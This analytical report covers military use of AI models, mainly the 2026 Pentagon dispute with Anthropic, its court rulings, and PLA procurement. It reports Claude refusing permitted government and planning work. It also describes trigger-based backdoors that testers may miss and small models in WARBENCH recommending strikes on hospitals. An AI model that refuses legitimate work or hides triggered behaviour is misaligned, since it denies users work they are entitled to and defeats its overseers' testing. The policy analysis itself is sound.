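Alibaba sued the Pentagon in June over its classification as a Chinese military affiliate. Global Voices' *Alibaba sues Pentagon to denounce being classified as a Chinese military affiliate* (2026) describes the evidence that the Pentagon gave the court. Some of it concerns censorship software or Alibaba's seat on a government committee for AI standards. The closest link to the military is Qianxun, a satellite-positioning company that Alibaba set up with Norinco, a state arms maker. Alibaba gave up its 50% share in 2018, although its executives allegedly still control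 a large stake. Alibaba answers that every firm in China, including American ones, has to obey local law, and that its customers are businesses and consumers.

The evidence Global Voices describes does not include a contract to supply the PLA with a language model. If PLA researchers downloaded Alibaba's Qwen, that would not prove that Alibaba cooperated, just as ChatBIT did not make Meta a Chinese military supplier. The Pentagon's legal test for listing a company covers much more than helping the PLA with AI, so a listing is poor evidence of which models Chinese forces use.

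The list's history is also a reason for caution. In February, before Trump's visit to Beijing, the Pentagon posted an updated list and quickly withdrew it with little explanation, according to Prothom Alo's *US says BYD, Baidu, Alibaba and other tech giants*. That version left out the memory-chip makers CXMT and YMTC, but they were back on the June list. CXMT sued the Pentagon in August, and the phone maker Xiaomi got itself removed by suing in 2021, according to The Indian Express' *Chipmaker CXMT sues Pentagon over ‘Chinese military company’ designation*.

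Alibaba has so far won relief from a lobbying rule, but it remains on the Pentagon's list of Chinese military companies. American law stops the Pentagon from hiring companies that share lobbyists with a listed firm, and Alibaba had parted with dozens of lobbyists as a result. On 26 October a federal judge blocked the rule for Alibaba on free-speech grounds. The court left the company on the list because it first wants to examine the Pentagon's evidence, as Fakti.bg's *Alibaba wins legal battle against Pentagon* (2026) explains. The injunction does not cover other listed companies, according to The Legal 500's *Alibaba Wins Injunction Against DOW’s CMC Lobbying Ban* (2026).

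### What stands in the PLA's way

China last fought a major war in 1979, so the PLA has few recent combat records to train or test its systems. The Foreign Policy Research Institute counts "combat-proven operational data" among America's advantages. Simulations such as the virtual commander's exercises can partly make up for the shortage, but they reproduce their designers' ideas of how an enemy behaves. Many PLA requests are for collecting basic data, such as ocean noise, temperature and shipping traffic. An AI system for finding submarines needs such data to learn what is unusual.

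The PLA's command system could both encourage the adoption of decision-support systems and make it riskier. According to Probasco and colleagues, the PLA wants these systems partly because it does not trust its officers' judgment. But the systems are safest when officers can recognise a bad recommendation and feel free to reject it. Officers may hesitate to overrule a system that was installed because their commanders doubted them. American staff, who had more recent experience of war than PLA officers, still relied too heavily on Maven before the Minab strike, according to officials who described the Pentagon's investigation.

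Security concerns slow the PLA's adoption of foundation models, as they do the Pentagon's. Unit 96941 had to build its own model because it could not put classified material into someone else's. Chinese scholars often write about the difficulty of protecting military networks, and a model that can read a headquarters' files gives spies another way to get them.

The PLA is also short of good chips. It has requested Nvidia and AMD processors in some tenders. CSET's *The National Security Case for Limiting China's Access to Advanced U.S. Compute* (2026) uses PLA procurement documents to argue for keeping these chips from China. Reuters found PLA affiliates seeking and using Huawei chips, so the shortage probably does more to limit how many people can use a model at once than to prevent use altogether.

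### Whether China fields models faster

The best evidence that the Chinese military moves quickly is its tenders, which often give suppliers only three to six months to deliver. The Pentagon took about five months from its July 2025 contracts to put Gemini on GenAI.mil, and about thirteen for ChatGPT and Grok. But the Chinese figure is a deadline, and outsiders don't know how often suppliers meet it. The Pentagon missed its own 30-day deadline with ChatGPT. Suppliers also deliver a prototype well before a unit uses it routinely.

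DeepSeek released R1 in January 2025, and MP-IDSA's source for the military hospitals dates from July. If the reports are right and the hospitals used R1, the fielding delay was roughly six months at most for one low-risk use. That would be quick, but American delays have varied too much for it to prove an advantage. It is also weak evidence of how quickly a targeting staff could field a model, because targeting systems need more testing and run on secret networks.

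Most public evidence of wide or serious military use of foundation models concerns the US. About half a million Pentagon staff use generative AI nearly every day, and Claude ran inside Maven during a war. No public source documents anything comparable in the PLA. But the PLA has little reason to publish such information, so this lack of evidence is a weaker sign of limited use than it would be for the Pentagon.

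The PLA buys many small AI projects on short deadlines from a wide range of suppliers, and its researchers try out new models soon after they appear. This doesn't establish that China fields foundation models faster, because how long a model takes to reach ordinary units is unknown. With a six-month capability lag and an eight-month American delay, the formula for the effective lead puts American forces one month ahead if the Chinese delay is three months, and 16 months ahead if it is 18.

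Better evidence could come from the same procurement sites. A contract to maintain or upgrade a language model that a named unit already runs would show that the unit had kept it, and its date would put an upper limit on the delay. Chin reports that some of Shanghai Jiao Tong's contracts were to develop or maintain AI systems, so similar notices for language models may already exist.

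## When a supplier limits military use

The PLA can build a system on a Chinese open-weight model without asking the company that made it. The Pentagon mostly buys closed models, so it needs the maker's consent. In 2026 the Pentagon cut off Anthropic, until then its only supplier of models for classified work, because the company would not allow Claude to be used for mass surveillance of Americans or in weapons that select and attack targets without a human decision.

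### From "all lawful uses" to the March designation

The two exceptions predate the dispute, according to the agreed facts in Judge Rita Lin's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, 2026). The Pentagon began using Claude Gov, a version of the model for national security work, in March 2025. Its staff could use it to analyse foreign intelligence and for offensive cyber operations, but the usage policy already contained both exceptions. The Pentagon was satisfied enough with these terms to give Anthropic a top-secret facility clearance, after 18 months of vetting, and the July 2025 contract.

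In autumn 2025 Anthropic and the Pentagon discussed putting Claude on GenAI.mil, and the Pentagon asked Anthropic to accept "all lawful uses" instead of its own restrictions. Anthropic dropped all but two of its restrictions. From 4 December, Emil Michael of the Pentagon and Dario Amodei of Anthropic exchanged drafts by email. In January 2026 Hegseth made "any lawful use" a standard term for AI contracts.

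An overseas operation that month made the talks harder. RedState's *DC Circuit Backs Pentagon in AI Showdown With Anthropic* (2026) identifies it as the capture of the Venezuelan leader Nicolás Maduro. An Anthropic executive asked a software vendor about Claude's use in the operation. Michael later cited the question as a reason for distrust, although Amodei had told the Pentagon that Anthropic had no objection to the use.

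On 24 February Hegseth met Amodei, praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities" and gave Anthropic until 5 p.m. on 27 February to agree. He threatened to label the company a supply chain risk if it refused, or to use the Defense Production Act to force it to supply Claude without restrictions. Lin noted that the first threat implies that the company is a danger to national security and the second that it is essential. Amodei replied publicly on 26 February that Anthropic "cannot in good conscience" agree.

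At 3:47 p.m. on 27 February, before the deadline, President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology, giving the Pentagon and others six months to phase it out. About an hour later, Hegseth announced the designation and told all military contractors to end any commercial activity with Anthropic. Claude was running in Maven when the war with Iran began the next day.

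Hegseth signed the formal designations on 3 March under two laws, and the department's chief information officer then ordered staff to remove Anthropic's products within 180 days. On 4 March Michael emailed Amodei about the latest contract draft, writing, "I think we are very close here."

### Two laws and two rulings

Anthropic sued in both San Francisco and Washington on 9 March, because a different court hears challenges under each law. In San Francisco, Judge Lin suspended the measures before her on 26 March. On 8 April the federal appeals court in Washington, the D.C. Circuit, refused to suspend the other designation during a war. Acting Attorney General Todd Blanche called the ruling a "resounding victory for military readiness", according to MeriTalk's *Federal Court Denies Anthropic’s Bid to Temporarily Block DOD Blacklisting*.

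In June the government also restricted Anthropic's sales abroad, with the licence rule that cut foreign customers off from Fable until 1 July.

Lin ruled for Anthropic on 27 August. She found that the government had punished the company for criticising it in public, which violates the First Amendment, and had given it no chance to respond beforehand. The law in her case concerns the risk that an "adversary" may sabotage a system, and she saw no reason to expect Anthropic to do so. She also found that the risk assessment had come from Michael, who was negotiating with the company at the time, although the Pentagon's rules assign such assessments to its intelligence chief.

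On 25 September the D.C. Circuit ruled 2–1 for the Pentagon under the other law, the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018. That law covers the risk that "any person" may sabotage "or otherwise manipulate" a product. Judge Gregory Katsas held that Anthropic manipulates Claude by training it to refuse tasks. He accepted that the company had "noble intentions", but wrote that the law depends on "what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it" (Huamani, 2026, *Federal court says Pentagon can label Anthropic a supply chain risk*). Judge Karen Henderson dissented because she thought Congress meant the law for hostile acts such as foreign sabotage, not for an American company that openly builds safety restrictions into its products.

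The two courts applied different definitions of a supply chain risk, so both rulings on that point can stand. They disagreed more directly about the Pentagon's motive. The Pentagon kept negotiating with Anthropic after the company had spoken publicly about AI safety. The D.C. Circuit took this as evidence that the Pentagon was not retaliating for speech. Lin took it as evidence that officials never believed Anthropic was dangerous, since they would probably not have sought a contract with a company they thought might sabotage them.

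As a result, the Pentagon can keep Claude out of its own systems and its contractors' military work, but other federal agencies may use it. By early October a spokesperson had told MeriTalk that the department "has ceased the use of Anthropic products". On 13 October Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit to reconsider, arguing that the majority had turned a law about hostile foreigners into one that could reach every contractor, according to The Vanguard USA's *Anthropic seeks D.C. Circuit rehearing on supply chain label*. The government opposed the request on 18 November (Foretek, 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*). Two days later Michael told CNBC that Anthropic was "definitely" still a supply chain risk.

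### Veto or condition of sale

The Pentagon objects to a supplier deciding how the military may use its technology. Hegseth accused Anthropic of wanting "veto power over the operational decisions of the United States military". In his view, the law already limits what soldiers may do, and officials who answer to the president and the voters should apply it. According to Michael, Anthropic's leaders said at a meeting in December that the Pentagon would have to call the company in real time to get an exception to one of its limits. A commander in the middle of an operation can't wait for that. The America First Policy Institute's *AFPI Responds to Federal Court’s Ruling* adds that a vendor that can withhold or alter a critical technology creates a risk even if it doesn't intend sabotage.

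Anthropic says it accepts that the Pentagon, not a private company, makes military decisions, and that it has never objected to a particular operation. It gives a different reason for each exception. On weapons, it argues that its training and testing show that Claude cannot yet choose targets reliably without a person, and that mistakes would be grave. On surveillance, it argues that AI makes new things possible "in ways that existing law was not written to address", so a use can be lawful and still violate people's rights. Amodei repeatedly offered to help the Pentagon move to another supplier.

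The two sides could in principle settle the argument about weapons by testing models against an agreed maximum error rate. Published tests give Anthropic some support for now, since even the best closed models on WARBENCH sometimes recommended unlawful actions. Better models would not settle the argument about surveillance, because they make surveillance more effective. Only Congress could settle that, by deciding what the government may do with the data.

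Anthropic's conditions amount to a veto only if the military has no other model ready, as was the case on classified networks in February 2026. At the February meeting, Hegseth said the Pentagon had many other vendors to choose from. If so, a company that declines to sell for certain purposes can't stop the military from pursuing them. The veto argument was strong mainly because the Pentagon had relied on a single supplier.

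The Pentagon's argument about unclear limits is stronger. The two sides disagreed over whether the contract covered the January operation, and such a disagreement can arise at a critical moment. However, Michael's account of the limits is doubtful. He told CNBC in November that Anthropic forbids battle management and weapons development, according to Freedom Bunker's *“Definitely” A Supply Chain Risk* (2026). RedState, which is sympathetic to the administration, reports that Anthropic permitted weapons development, and Claude was used in Maven throughout the war with Iran. Michael may have been describing the company's ordinary commercial terms.

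### What the replacement showed about readiness

On 10 September Michael estimated that the Pentagon had moved "about 90%" of its classified work off Anthropic's models, Vincent reported. Michael did not say whether he was counting systems, users or tasks. The department missed its 180-day deadline of 1 September by about a month. The whole change took a little over seven months, about as long as the Pentagon took to add ChatGPT to GenAI.mil after announcing it. The Pentagon probably needs about that long to bring in a supplier it has not already approved.

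Michael said that Maven's users liked newer versions of ChatGPT "a lot better" than Claude. They were probably comparing a Claude from the winter with a ChatGPT from the summer, because the Pentagon had little reason to install new versions of Claude after February. If so, they noticed a difference of about half a year, which is roughly the American lead over China. Michael's remark seems to support the view that no single model matters much, but on this reading it is modest evidence that a lead of this size matters to users.

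Palantir's Shyam Sankar said the replacement had no operational impact, which supports the opposite view. Both men could be right if officers prefer the newer model but would have planned the same strikes with the older one. Neither has published error rates or planning times from before and after the change.

The Pentagon treated Mythos differently. The National Security Agency, part of the department, was reportedly starting to use it in April, weeks after the designation. Michael told CNBC in May that the model was "a separate national security moment" because of its ability to find software flaws. In November, CNBC asked him whether the Pentagon used Claude at all. He said it did not use Claude for "war activities" or for the things Anthropic refuses to do, which is narrower than the spokesperson's October statement. The department enforced its ban where rival models could do the work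 and seems to have made an exception where Anthropic had the strongest model. This fits test evidence that having the best model matters more in cyber operations than in staff work.

Contractors bore much of the cost of the change, partly because their instructions kept changing:

- **27 February:** Hegseth's post barred them from any business with Anthropic, even unrelated to the military.
- **5 March:** the chief information officer's memorandum barred Anthropic's products from Pentagon contracts.
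- **26 March:** Lin suspended Hegseth's order and one of the two designations.
- **8 April:** the D.C. Circuit left the other designation in force, so contractors could use Claude, but not in Pentagon work.

Trade associations told Lin's court that their members faced "a compliance crisis" and had to re-engineer products to keep their contracts. The September ruling left unclear what counts as Pentagon work. National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds the Anthropic Ban* raises the question of whether the ban covers a contractor's accounting software that runs on Claude. It also reports that contractors have received requests, in varying forms, to certify that they don't use Anthropic's products, and that some may remove them entirely to be safe. Michael's 90% doesn't count any months engineers spend removing a working tool, which improves nothing for the forces.

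### Refusals that a contract cannot remove

A contract limits what the military is allowed to do with a model, but it doesn't stop the model from answering a request. Developers also train models to decline requests that look harmful. These refusals can block work that the contract permits, because a request that would be suspicious from a member of the public may be routine for an intelligence analyst.

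PJ Media's *Claude's Ethical Limits Just Lost to Pentagon Procurement Law* (2026) reports that, according to the appeals court's record, Claude refused some government requests that involved threat assessments, classified documents and intercepted material describing violence. In 2025 the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention ran into refusals because it was using the commercial Claude. Anthropic worked with the agency and its vendors to fix the problem, and Lin saw no sign that the agency was unhappy with the result.

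In a more recent case, the MA-Bench test of mission analysis, Claude Fable 5.1 left nine briefs unfinished, at most 30% of those it began. The work was ordinary staff planning and involved neither of Anthropic's two exceptions. If the unfinished briefs were spread at random, a planner could try again, and three attempts would produce at least one finished brief about 97% of the time. If the model stopped every time on the same three of the ten crises, trying again would not help, and those crises might well be the most violent ones.

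An unfinished brief is easier to notice than an omission. Some refusals are also right. The small models in WARBENCH often authorised strikes on hospitals, where refusing would have been more useful. The Pentagon has good reason to want fewer mistaken refusals, but not to want a model that never refuses.

MeriTalk's *DC Circuit Upholds Pentagon’s Anthropic Supply Chain Risk Designation* quotes Katsas as saying that Anthropic was "willing and able to enforce contractual restrictions through model training", so a defence system that relied on Claude might "fail to engage". Lin found, however, that Anthropic cannot see, change or shut down a model once the Pentagon has installed it. Both findings can be true, because a company could still put a new restriction into the next version.

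The government narrowed its case. On 17 March Michael declared that Anthropic might well alter Claude or shut it off during an operation, but a week later he wrote only about the risk in updates. Every supplier sends updates, and the government conceded that Claude is no riskier than any other model whose workings outsiders can't inspect. The way to guard against a hidden restriction is to test each version before using it, as the Pentagon and its cloud providers did with Claude. The Pentagon now has fewer testers and a 30-day target for new models, so it is more likely to miss a restriction in another company's model.

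### Ways to depend less on one company

| Remedy | What it would have changed in 2026 | Security objection |
|---|---|---|
| Several suppliers | Another model would already have been running on classified networks | More models to test and more companies to protect from spies |
| "Any lawful use" contracts | No dispute over the two exceptions | The clause does not change what a model refuses or reveal hidden behaviour |
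| Government-tuned models | Fewer refusals in intelligence and planning | A thief would get a model with fewer safeguards |
| Open-weight models that the military runs itself | No company could end the military's right to use or alter the model | Most of the best ones are Chinese, and opponents can study all of them |

Michael's preferred remedy is to use several suppliers. This is the quickest protection if a second model is already installed and approved. But if four companies each release two or three versions a year, testers must examine eight to twelve. If each thorough evaluation takes two months, as assumed earlier, that is 16 to 24 months of work every year.

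Suppliers may also drop out together. If two suppliers each had an independent 10% chance of dropping out in a given year, the Pentagon would lose both in only 1% of years. But the chances are probably not independent. Employees of OpenAI and Google filed a brief supporting Anthropic, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's docket for *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*, and Google left Project Maven in 2018 after its staff protested. Henderson warned that the ruling leaves contractors to accept the secretary's demands or risk the label. That risk may make current suppliers comply, but it also gives other companies a reason not to become suppliers.

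Contract terms matter less than Hegseth's memorandum suggests. OpenAI's agreement limits its models to the cloud, which keeps them out of weapons and field equipment whatever the usage clause permits. Even if Anthropic had signed, the Pentagon would still have had its stated fear that the company could secretly alter its model. Government lawyers told Lin's court that Anthropic could do so "regardless of" the department's contractual rights.

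A government-tuned model such as Claude Gov deals with mistaken refusals more directly, because the developer can train it on the work analysts do. But the supplier has to repeat the tuning for every new version, which makes the 30-day target harder to meet. The supplier also keeps control of the next version.

Open-weight models give the military the most control because it can retrain them on secret data and remove refusals that get in the way, both without the maker's consent. Anthropic couldn't switch off the installed Claude either, so the advantage over a closed model is mostly the right to alter and keep it.

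Open-weight models would also be a useful backup. When a dispute stops updates, the installed closed model falls another month behind the frontier every month. If open-weight models trail the frontier by four months, a new one becomes the better choice after four months of dispute. The Anthropic dispute lasted seven months, so with that lag an open-weight model would have become the better choice before it ended. With an eight-month lag, the old Claude would have stayed ahead throughout.

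The Pentagon could not easily use the best open-weight models, because most of them are Chinese. A developer can train a model to behave normally until its input contains a particular trigger, and testers who don't know the trigger may never find it. Washington is already restricting one Chinese developer, DeepSeek, and *DeepSeek Order Raises Stakes For AI Supply Chain Diligence* (Howard and Lerman, 2026) presents the new federal restrictions as a sign that the government increasingly relies on supply chain powers. NVIDIA, one of the Pentagon's eight suppliers, publishes open-weight models that avoid the concern about Chinese origin but are less capable. An opponent can download those too and search at leisure for inputs that mislead them. The risk is small for a model that sorts maintenance records on a closed network, and much larger for one that reads messages or images an enemy can tamper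 with.
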